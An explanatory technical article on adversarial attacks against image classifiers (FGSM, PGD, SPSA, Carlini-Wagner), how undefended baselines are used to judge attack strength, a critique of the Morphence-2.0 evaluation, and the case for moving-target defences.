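# How moving-target defences against adversarial examples are evaluated against undefended baselines

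## Adversarial examples and the four attacks

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on photographs that someone has deliberately altered, even when the change is too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier labels it wrongly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Many papers have since studied attacks, which are procedures for finding such changes, and defences against them.

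A moving-target defence changes which classifier answers a query, either by drawing from a pool of models or by replacing the models over time, so that an attack prepared against one model may fail on the next. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021), for example, builds a pool of models from a single base model and replaces the pool with a new one after a set number of queries.

Designers of moving-target defences usually report the benefit as a gain over an undefended baseline, which is a fixed, ordinarily trained classifier facing the same attacks. Four attacks recur in these comparisons: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W). They produce rather different adversarial examples, and the differences matter more against a moving-target defence than against a fixed classifier.

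### Sizes, budgets and scores

A computer holds an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784. Write $x$ for the list, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the classifier and $\delta$ for the change that the attacker adds. Then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

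$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that measures the size of the whole list of changes as one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by much. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 in both. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, did not say which norm is best and noted that none matches human perception perfectly.

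The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the stated norm. Some authors write it on the 0-to-1 scale and others on the 0-to-255 scale of stored images, so "ε = 8" and "ε = 8/255" usually mean the same L∞ budget, about 0.03. A budget can also be too large to test a defence meaningfully. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

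Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a given attack. Experimenters cannot try every change within the budget, so they run a search procedure and count an image as correct if the search fails, even if a damaging change exists. The figure is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best attack within the same budget. If one attack leaves 400 of 1,000 images correctly labelled and another leaves 50, the best attack leaves at most 50, and the figure of 400 mostly reflects the weakness of the first attack.

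In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this gap a classifier's "obscurity" to an attack, defined as the difference between the worst loss that exists inside the budget and the loss the attack finds. A high score can't distinguish a classifier that has few adversarial examples from one whose adversarial examples are hard for that attack to find. One common precaution is to run several attacks and keep the lowest result. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) does this with FGSM, two versions of PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack (a standard bundle of stronger attacks).

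### Access and transfer

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can use. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient here measures how quickly the loss, a measure of the classifier's error, changes as each pixel value increases. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or a substitute model that the attacker can inspect.

Substitutes are useful because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change that fools one model also fools another. Carlini and Wagner, summarising earlier work, note that this happens between models with different training sets, and even between neural networks and quite different kinds of classifier. A transferred attack makes the adversarial example on one model and submits it to another. Uesato and colleagues stress that its success depends heavily on how similar the two models are. A failed transfer is therefore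 weak evidence that the second model is robust. Moving-target defences help only to the extent that examples made on one model fail on whichever model handles the query.

### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

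$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The whole attack costs one gradient computation.

A linear classifier shows why the sign is the right thing to keep. Suppose a classifier takes three inputs, multiplies them by the weights $w=(2,-1,3)$, adds a constant, and answers "yes" when the resulting score is above zero. For some input whose correct label is "yes" the score is 0.5, and the attacker has an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Each input has its own separate limit, so the attacker loses nothing by pushing every one of them as far as it will go: down by 0.1 where the weight is positive, up by 0.1 where it is negative. The change is $\delta=(-0.1,\,+0.1,\,-0.1)$, and the score moves by

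$$2(-0.1) + (-1)(0.1) + 3(-0.1) = -0.6 .$$

The score falls from 0.5 to −0.1 and the label flips. In general, the largest possible fall is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which here is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Random noise of the same size is far less effective. Of the eight ways to move three inputs up or down by 0.1, only this one flips the label, and the average change in the score across all eight is zero.

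The effect looks modest with three inputs, but Goodfellow and colleagues observed that it grows with the number of inputs. If there are $n$ weights with average magnitude $m$, the score can change by $\varepsilon m n$, so thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

For a linear classifier, no change within the L∞ budget raises the loss more than FGSM's. For a neural network, FGSM is an approximation that treats the loss as linear all the way to the edge of the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are linear enough for this approximation to work, and that their linearity is the main reason adversarial examples exist. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described that explanation as generally accepted, but later measurements count against it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*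 (2019) traced the regions on which a network's output is exactly linear. It found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the output bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still often fools undefended networks, but if the loss bends before the edge of the budget, a single long step will tend to miss the point where the loss is highest.

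### PGD: many small steps

Projected gradient descent takes the gradient again after each short move. From the current point $x^t$ it computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than the budget and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings the result back inside the budget. For the L∞ norm the projection is only clipping. If a pixel began at 0.50, the budget is 0.1 and a step has carried it to 0.63, the projection sets it to 0.60. (An implementation also clips values that fall outside the valid pixel range.)

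Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point inside the budget, not from the image itself, and can repeat the run from new random points and keep the most damaging result. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 inside a budget of 0.3. When training networks on CIFAR-10, they took 7 steps of 2 inside a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the search can reach the limit and still have steps left to change direction. On the three-input classifier above, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient has the same signs everywhere.

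Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the worst change within the budget by restarting it 100,000 times on each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they said that isolated worse points might exist. The conjecture assumes that the model's gradients are informative, and a defence can make them uninformative without removing any adversarial examples.

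PGD is also the core of adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions, which they regenerated against the current model as training went on. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a nested problem, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$. The attack solves the inner maximisation by finding the worst change for each image, and ordinary training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner maximisation because, with larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to resist FGSM's narrow set of changes but remained vulnerable to PGD. The method requires several extra gradient computations per training step. It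 also needs larger networks than ordinary training does, and the small ones they trained against PGD sometimes learned only to give every image the same label.

### SPSA: gradients from queries

Sometimes an attacker has no gradient to use, because the model is hidden behind a query interface or because a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, comes before the network. In other cases a gradient exists but doesn't help the attacker find adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Uesato and colleagues turned to SPSA, an optimisation method that James Spall published in 1992. It needs only the model's outputs, but these must be numerical scores, not just the winning label.

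The attack works in rounds to reduce the margin $g$, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin is negative when the classifier is wrong.

1. Draw a random list $v$ with one entry per pixel value, each +1 or −1 with equal chance.
2. Query the model at two opposite offsets, $x^t+hv$ and $x^t-hv$, with a small $h$ (Uesato and colleagues used 0.01).
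3. Form the estimate $\hat g = \dfrac{g(x^t+hv)-g(x^t-hv)}{2h}\,v$.
4. Repeat with $n$ independent draws and average the estimates.
5. Step against the average, then project back into the budget as in PGD.

It may seem odd that two queries can say anything about thousands of slopes at once. They say very little, and the averaging does the work. On the three-input classifier, with the score as the margin, the draw $v=(1,1,1)$ gives a difference of 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 and so the estimate (4, 4, 4), which has the wrong sign in the second place. The draw (1, 1, −1) gives (−2, −2, 2), the draw (1, −1, 1) gives (6, −6, 6), and (−1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0). The average of these four is (2, −1, 3), exactly the weights. (The four remaining draws are the same ones with all signs reversed, and they give the same estimates.)

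Each single estimate of a slope equals the true slope plus the slopes of all the other inputs, each with a random sign. These extra terms average to zero, and the typical error of an average over $n$ draws shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture had slopes of equal size, the typical error of one estimate would be about 55 times the size of the slope, and averaging over 8,192 draws would reduce it to about 0.6 times. SPSA is therefore a much weaker attack when it uses few draws. When Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used image network, raising the number of draws per step from 256 to 8,192 lowered accuracy under attack from 29% to 0%.

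A strong SPSA attack can take about 1.6 million queries per image, with 8,192 draws per step, two queries per draw and up to 100 steps, although Uesato and colleagues report that many runs finish within ten steps. The extra queries gain little where gradients are informative. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) compared SPSA with PGD on an adversarially trained network and found that they reached similar loss values, with SPSA seldom ahead. SPSA is mainly useful as a check on the gradients, which were probably misleading if it does much better than PGD.

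A moving target adds noise of another kind. Suppose the defence draws a model at random for every query, and the pool holds a second three-input classifier with the same weights whose scores are all 0.05 higher. When one classifier answers at one offset and its sibling answers at the other, the difference contains an extra 0.05, and dividing by $2h = 0.02$ turns that into 2.5, as large as the slopes that the attacker wants to measure. The error still has random signs and still averages out, but it takes more draws. (Averaging true gradients over a defence's random choices, known as expectation over transformation, rests on the same idea.)

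### C&W: the smallest change that works

FGSM, PGD and SPSA all fix the budget and try to do damage inside it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around and searched for the least distortion that changes the label. Their attack works on the logits $Z$, the raw class scores that a network computes before it converts them into probabilities. In its L2 form, for a chosen wrong label $t$, it solves

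$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, \ell(x+\delta), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The term $\ell$ is positive as long as some other class outscores the target and reaches zero where they tie. The constant $c$ sets the weight of misclassification relative to distortion. If $c$ is too small, the optimal solution barely changes the image, and if it is too large, distance has almost no influence on the search. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that still succeeds, running many steps of gradient descent at each value. In one of their comparisons they try 20 values with 10,000 steps each. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they rewrite it as $\tfrac12(\tanh u+1)$ and search over $u$, which can take any value. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes an untargeted version, which accepts any wrong label and puts the true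 class's logit minus the highest other logit inside the outer maximum.

The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets the lead that the attack seeks for the target class. The term $\ell$ cannot fall below $-\kappa$, so once the target class leads by $\kappa$, a larger lead no longer reduces the loss, and the distance term pulls the image back towards the original. With $\kappa=0$, the value that Carlini and Wagner used for their main results, the image ends just past the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that any further slight perturbation may then undo the misclassification. A larger $\kappa$ makes the misclassification harder to undo but requires a larger distortion.

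The three-input classifier illustrates the contrast with FGSM and PGD. Its score is again the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. Suppose an attacker prepares every example on this classifier, but the sibling whose scores are 0.05 higher may classify them instead.

| Attack on the first classifier | L2 size | Largest single change | Score on the first classifier | Score on the sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
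| FGSM or PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.100 | −0.10 (wrong) | −0.05 (wrong) |
| C&W, κ = 0 | 0.134 | 0.107 | just below 0 (wrong) | just below 0.05 (right) |
| C&W, κ = 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.129 | −0.10 (wrong) | −0.05 (wrong) |

FGSM and PGD use the whole perturbation budget even though a smaller change would have been enough, and the extra change also pushes their example across the decision boundary of a near-identical copy of the target classifier. C&W at κ = 0 makes only the smallest L2 change that fools the target, so its example fails on the copy. SPSA falls in between, depending on its stopping rule. Uesato and colleagues ended a run early only when the margin had passed −5, well beyond the boundary.

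Carlini and Wagner measured how κ affects transfer between networks. They trained two MNIST models, each on half of the training data, made adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily from κ = 0 to about κ = 20, where it levelled off near 100%. When the receiving model used defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened outputs of another, full transfer required κ = 40. These values do not carry over to other networks, because κ is in units of logits and one network's logits can be many times larger than another's. Still, the result means that a pool of models can look strong against C&W at κ = 0 even if it is weak, because the examples fool the model they were made on by almost no margin and so may not transfer.

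C&W is awkward to score against an L∞ budget. In the table, C&W at κ = 0 makes the smaller L2 change but exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.1, because it puts most of its change on the input with the heaviest weight. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful regardless of the size of the change, and reported the average distance. To convert such results into accuracy under attack, an evaluator has to set a budget afterwards and discard the examples that exceed it. Amich and Eshete state a single L∞ limit of 0.3 for all their attacks, including C&W.

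Some results labelled "CW" come from a different procedure. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to maximise the error within a fixed budget, with Carlini and Wagner's misclassification term as the loss, in a plain version and with κ = 50. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* also pairs PGD with that loss. This hybrid does not minimise distortion, and how far it goes past the boundary depends on κ and the budget.

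## How accurate undefended classifiers are under attack

An ordinarily trained classifier usually loses nearly all its accuracy to a competent attack, even when the perturbation budget is small. In *Ares*, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) trained three common networks on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way for their experiments on moving targets. Ten steps of PGD, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, reduced each network's accuracy from about 93% to about 2%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, includes one ordinarily trained network for comparison. That network's accuracy under attack is 0.0%, both at the same L∞ budget and at an L2 budget of 0.5.

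RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). The four attacks are two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that needs only queries. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

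Designers of moving-target defences measure their own undefended networks, and the accuracies they report are often higher. For *Morphence-2.0*, an extension of the Morphence defence, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) ran all four usual attacks on two undefended networks, with 5,000 test images for each. The table shows their results beside the others. Accuracies are percentages, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

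| Undefended network | Stated L∞ budget | No attack | FGSM | PGD | C&W | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Amich and colleagues | 0.3 | 99.72 | 9.98 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 29.04 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Amich and colleagues | 0.3 | 83.63 | 19.98 | 10.13 | 1.25 | 38.96 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Ahmed and colleagues | 8/255 | 93.07 | – | 2.25 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, Ahmed and colleagues | 8/255 | 93.65 | – | 1.46 | – | – | – |
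| CIFAR-10, VGG11, Ahmed and colleagues | 8/255 | 92.39 | – | 2.55 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench | 8/255 | 94.78 | – | – | – | – | 0.0 |

### Two uses of an undefended figure

An undefended classifier's accuracy under attack is a useful test of the attack, because the experimenter knows roughly what the result should be. At the usual perturbation budgets, the accuracy of a fixed, undefended network should fall to nearly zero. If the network still labels 40% of images correctly, the most likely explanation is that the attack is weak or badly tuned, and its results on a defended model deserve little trust.

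Designers also measure a defence's gain from this figure. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a second ResNet-18 adversarially, its accuracy was 51.59% under the attack that reduced the ordinary one to 2.25%, a gain of 49 points, but its accuracy on clean images was about 10 points lower. The best model on RobustBench in April 2026, another fixed classifier, reached 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images after adversarial training that included 300 million synthetic images.

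The two uses are connected, because a weak attack distorts the gain. Let $a_u$ and $a_d$ be the accuracy of the undefended and the defended model against the best attack within the budget, and let $e_u$ and $e_d$ be the amounts by which the attack actually used overstates them. Then the reported gain is

$$(a_d+e_d)-(a_u+e_u) = (a_d-a_u)+(e_d-e_u).$$

The first bracket on the right is the real gain, and the second is error, which can be positive or negative. Suppose the best attack would reduce both models' accuracy to zero, so the defence adds nothing. A weak attack that leaves accuracy at 40% on the undefended model and 60% on the defended one would give a reported gain of 20 points. An attack that reduces accuracy to zero on the undefended model but leaves it at 60% on the defended one would give a reported gain of 60 points. The second attack passes the test on the undefended model, but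 its reported gain is further from the real gain of zero.

If the undefended model's accuracy falls to zero, $a_u$ and $e_u$ are both zero and the gain equals the defended accuracy, including any overstatement. Subtracting the baseline then adds no information about the defence. The baseline can still reveal that an attack is failing even on an undefended model, which should be easy to fool.

### Applying the test to Morphence-2.0

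On MNIST, PGD and C&W reduce undefended accuracy to 0.3% and 0.0%, about as low as expected. SPSA reduces it only to 29.04%, although the PGD result suggests that almost every image has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

The CIFAR-10 figures are stranger. SPSA leaves nearly 39% of the images correctly labelled and PGD leaves 10.13%, even though Amich and colleagues state an L∞ limit of 0.3 for all attacks on both datasets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 9.6 times the 8/255 that Ahmed and colleagues allowed, and an attacker could completely erase a low-contrast photograph by changing every pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 to a middle grey of 0.5. (A limit of 0.3 is normal for MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white and a digit survives the change.) The 10.13% is also several times what ten steps of PGD left on any of Ahmed and colleagues' networks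 with the much smaller limit.

The networks differ, so the comparison isn't exact. But three architectures in *Ares* ended within about a point of one another and a fourth on RobustBench ended at zero, so it is unlikely that Amich and colleagues happened to train an unusually robust network. The attack settings are more likely to explain why their undefended CIFAR-10 figures are so high. Amich and Eshete list these settings in an appendix to the first Morphence paper, and the second paper refers back to the first for details. Neither paper explains the high figures, so the explanations that follow are inferences from the settings.

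For FGSM, the appendix gives a pixel range of 0 to 1, but only for MNIST, and it doesn't give the scale of the CIFAR-10 images. Many programmers standardise such images first, subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.3 on standardised images would be about 0.075 on the 0-to-1 scale, which would make the anomaly smaller but would still be more than twice 8/255. The code that the group published on GitHub, under the name um-dsp, doesn't show which scale was used. Its default budget is 0.3, and the sample commands use that value for both datasets.

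The appendix gives the SPSA attack's settings as a learning rate of 0.01, 128 samples and 10 iterations. In common implementations, the learning rate is roughly the distance that a pixel moves in one step. Ten steps would then move it by about 0.1 at most, which is only a third of the stated budget.

The direction of each step would also be poor. By the calculation in the previous section, if all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture had slopes of equal size, averaging over 128 draws would leave a typical error about 4.9 times the size of the slope. The estimate would then have the right sign for only about 58% of the inputs, compared with 50% from guessing. On MNIST, which has fewer inputs, the share would be about 66%. The whole attack takes at most 2,560 queries per image, about 640 times fewer than the strongest version that Uesato and colleagues ran. Even with 256 draws per step, the accuracy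 of their undefended ResNet-50 stayed well above zero, so high accuracy under an attack with 128 draws is not surprising.

The PGD settings are harder to interpret. The appendix gives $\eta=0.5$, $\eta_{\min}=2.0$ and at most 100 iterations. The first two values make little sense as ordinary step sizes within an L∞ budget of 0.3, because a single step of 0.5 would move a pixel from its starting value past the limit. The same three numbers appear in samsclass.info's *ML 108*, a course exercise that runs a PGD attack from the SecML library and bounds the total change in the L1 or L2 norm. Amich and colleagues may have used the same attack, in which case their PGD figures rest on a different kind of budget from their FGSM figures, but the evidence is only circumstantial. The first paper used PGD to generate training examples and reported no PGD tests, so the settings may have changed by the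 second. The instructions for the published code list options for C&W, FGSM and SPSA but none for PGD.

The 10.13% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 is close to the 10% that a classifier would score by giving every image the same label, since the ten classes are equally common. PGD may have distorted the images so heavily that the network gave nearly all of them one label, which would still be correct for the images in that class. An attacker should be able to lower accuracy further, because the attacker knows each image's correct label and can push the image away from it. The FGSM figure on MNIST, 9.98%, could have the same cause or be a coincidence. Counting the labels that the network gave would show which.

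### Why FGSM leaves accuracy that PGD removes

PGD lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points more than FGSM on both of Amich and colleagues' networks. FGSM takes a single step, so it can overshoot the adversarial examples if the loss curves between the input and the edge of the perturbation budget.

A made-up case with one direction of movement shows how. Suppose that moving every pixel by $s$ in the FGSM direction gives the correct class a lead of

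$$g(s)=|s-0.1|-0.05 .$$

At $s=0$ the lead is 0.05 and the classifier is right. Moving forward lowers the lead, so FGSM moves forward by its whole budget of 0.3. At $s=0.3$ the lead has grown to 0.15, so the classifier is still right. The classifier is wrong only between $s=0.05$ and $s=0.15$. PGD with steps of 0.04 moves to 0.04, then 0.08, then 0.12. The slope has reversed at 0.12, so PGD returns to 0.08 and keeps alternating between those two points, where the classifier is wrong.

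With a budget of 0.1, FGSM would land on the worst point and succeed, so a larger budget makes it fail. This effect matters most at large budgets, and 0.3 is very large for CIFAR-10. FGSM's 19.98% on that network is best read as reflecting this weakness in the attack rather than the network's robustness.

### C&W figures need a stated distortion

C&W has the lowest accuracy figures in Amich and colleagues' table, but they are the hardest to compare with other results. The original attack has no limit on how much it can change an image, and without a limit an attacker can always succeed against a classifier that uses more than one label, if only by turning the image into one of something else. An accuracy of 0% under unbounded C&W therefore shows only that the attack's search works, and the more useful result is how large the changes were.

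Amich and colleagues report no distances for C&W. They state a limit of 0.3 that covers C&W, but the C&W formula in the first paper contains no such limit, and the appendix gives no C&W settings. It is unclear whether they discarded the examples that exceeded the limit, clipped them or kept them unchanged. The remaining 1.25% on CIFAR-10 may be images on which the search failed, or images whose smallest adversarial change was larger than 0.3.

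The confidence parameter $\kappa$, which controls how far past the decision boundary the attack goes, is also missing. That gap affects another set of figures in the first paper. Amich and Eshete used a method called Copycat, which queries a model, collects its answers and trains a substitute on them. They then made adversarial examples on the substitute and submitted them to the original. These are the results for the undefended networks:

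| Attack on the undefended network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, made on the network itself | 9.98% | 19.98% |
| FGSM, made on a copy | 40.33% | 16.95% |
| C&W, made on the network itself | 0.0% | 1.25% |
| C&W, made on a copy | 97.04% | 51.36% |

Under C&W, the accuracy of the same undefended MNIST network rises from 0.0% to 97.04% when the attacker prepares the examples on another model instead of on the network itself. The other model closely resembled the target, since it had the same architecture and Amich and Eshete trained it on transformed versions of the original training images. The result is what one would expect from C&W with $\kappa$ at or near zero. An undefended network's accuracy under C&W can therefore fall almost anywhere between total failure and total success, depending on which model the attacker used to make the examples.

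### Sanity checks on an attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists checks to run on an attack before trusting its results. One check is whether measured accuracy rises as the attack's budget grows. Any change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so accuracy against the best possible attack cannot rise. If measured accuracy does rise, as it would for FGSM in the made-up case above, the attack is missing examples it could have found. At very large budgets, accuracy should fall at least to the level of random guessing. A many-step attack should also do better than a single-step one.

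CoCalc's *fgsm tutorial*, which is written for beginners, uses the first of these checks. It runs FGSM against an MNIST network at several budgets and recommends including zero, which should reproduce the clean accuracy. It also says that larger budgets should lower accuracy further. Amich and colleagues tested only one budget, so their figures do not show whether accuracy would keep falling at larger ones.

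The undefended networks pass the check that a multi-step attack should be stronger than a single-step one, since PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM on both datasets. Results for the check on large budgets are mixed on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is large enough that accuracy should fall to the chance level of 10% or below. Accuracy falls to about 10% under PGD and well below that under C&W, but it remains at about 20% under FGSM and nearly 40% under SPSA.

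A further check compares direct attacks with transferred ones. An attacker who has the network's own gradients should do at least as well as one who works from a copy. This holds easily for C&W, and it holds for FGSM on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. There, FGSM examples made on the copy reduce accuracy to 16.95%, three points lower than examples made on the network itself. With 5,000 test images, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of that size. The likely reason is again the single long step. If the slope at the original image is a poor guide to the loss at a distance of 0.3, the slope of a similar network can be just as useful.

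Morphence may still provide some defence, but gains measured with three of the four attacks are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, two of them appear too weak or too coarse to measure the robustness of even an undefended network, and the papers don't give enough detail to reconstruct the settings of the third.

### Where the test stops being informative

An attack that easily breaks an undefended model can still be too weak for a defended one. Ordinary training leaves adversarial examples close to nearly every image, and the gradients usually point towards them, so a crude search will succeed. A defence may remove most of those examples, or it may leave them in place and make the gradients misleading. The same search finds fewer examples in both cases, and the undefended model's accuracy under attack does not show which has happened.

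Measured accuracy can vary slightly with the attack even for robust models. In an example from RobustBench's software instructions, one of its robust models keeps 58.0% accuracy under a basic PGD attack and 54.0% under the first of AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD. The sample has only 50 images, so the gap amounts to two of them. A basic PGD like this would reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to close to zero, so it would seem strong enough if tested only on such a network.

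AutoAttack can also overestimate the accuracy of defended models, even though it reduces the ordinarily trained network to 0.0%. For some defended models, the leaderboard lists a second, lower figure because someone later found a stronger attack. One entry, which adds an operator called MeanSparse to a network that others had trained adversarially, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% once evaluators had adapted PGD to the operator. Without that correction, it would have led the table. Another entry adds a neural ODE block to an existing robust network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when evaluators also made adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them.

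The largest relative drop was for k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that disrupts a network's gradients by changing its internal units. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% accuracy. Restarting AutoAttack's random-search component 30 times and a PGD component once lowered this to 7.40%. The leaderboard also lists 0.16% accuracy for a different network that used this defence, under an attack designed for the defence. All these evaluations used an attack that had already reduced an undefended network to zero, yet they overstated accuracy under attack by amounts ranging from about 2 points to more than 11.

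Croce and colleagues, who run RobustBench, invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. They also restrict which models can enter, because they believe a standard attack can estimate robustness accurately only for some kinds of model. An entry must have usable gradients and always give the same answer to the same input. The second condition excludes any defence that picks a model at random for each query. AutoAttack's perfect score against an ordinary fixed network is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do against a moving target.

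Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test of attack strength that does not use an undefended model. They keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a small new classifier, trained so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. The attacker then has to find these examples with the defence still in place. An attack that often fails is too weak to evaluate that defence, even if it succeeds against an ordinary network. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones. The researchers applied the test to thirteen published defences. For eleven of them, the attack from the original evaluation failed the test, while the stronger attacks that had since broken those defences passed.

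## The designers' case for moving-target defences

Designers of moving-target defences propose to keep changing a model so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. PGD and C&W attacks need the model's parameters, and a strong SPSA attack needs many thousands of its outputs. A company that leaves one classifier in service for months gives an attacker time to collect either.

### What an attacker gains from a fixed model

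Amich and Eshete adopt Ian Goodfellow's observation that earlier defences all deploy a fixed model, even though their methods differ. They argue that this helps an attacker in two ways. First, every answer comes from the same function, so the attacker can query the model over time and combine what the answers reveal. Second, an adversarial example that works once will keep working, because the model does not change.

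Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, add that an adversarial example that fools one copy of a product can fool every copy. Their main example is a driver-assistance system that reads road signs. The manufacturer installs the same network in every car, so an attacker who buys one car can extract the network from its memory and use it to design stickers for road signs that would mislead the whole fleet. Adversarial training may leave fewer adversarial examples to find, but any that remain work on every car until the next software update, and the training usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

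Designers also answer the charge that their defences rely on the attacker's ignorance. Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard rule in security, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a secret key. Song and colleagues treat the models that each car generates for itself after deployment as the key. They assume that the attacker has the factory model and the training data, and can know how new models are generated, including the probability distribution of the random numbers. The attacker lacks only the numbers that a particular car drew. Getting that car's models would require physical access to the car, and someone with physical access could do more direct damage. Amich and Eshete similarly argue that an attacker who knew Morphence's whole design would still find it hard to reproduce the exact pool of models in service.

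Moving-target defences have precedents in ordinary computer security. Some networks keep changing the addresses of their machines, and operating systems randomise where a program's parts sit in memory. These measures leave the underlying flaws in place but make them harder to exploit. Song and colleagues likewise say their defence is meant to make attacks harder, not to provide perfect security.

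The designers recognise that the comparison with a cryptographic key is imperfect. An attacker needs the exact key, but a close approximation of the model may be enough because adversarial examples transfer between similar models. Song and colleagues call their generated models only a "quasi-secret" for this reason. The argument therefore depends on how often an example made on one model fails on the next, and much of the design work goes into making the models differ while keeping them accurate.

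### How Morphence builds a pool

Morphence derives $n$ "student" models (ten in the main experiments) from an accurate base model. Each student goes through two or three steps.

1. **Noise on the weights.** Morphence adds a random number to every parameter of the base model. It draws the numbers from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has the density $\frac{1}{2\lambda}e^{-|z|/\lambda}$ for a shift of size $z$. The average size of a shift is $\lambda$, which Amich and Eshete set to 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. More noise moves a student further from the base model but can damage it beyond repair.
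2. **Retraining on transformed images.** The noise usually lowers accuracy, so each student trains again on its own version of the training set, made for example by rotating or shifting the images. If the student's accuracy stays too far below the base model's, Morphence goes back to the first step with less noise.
3. **Adversarial training for some students.** Morphence trains $p$ of the $n$ students on adversarial examples mixed with clean images. If a student then loses too much clean accuracy, it trains on clean images again, which may also undo some of its robustness.

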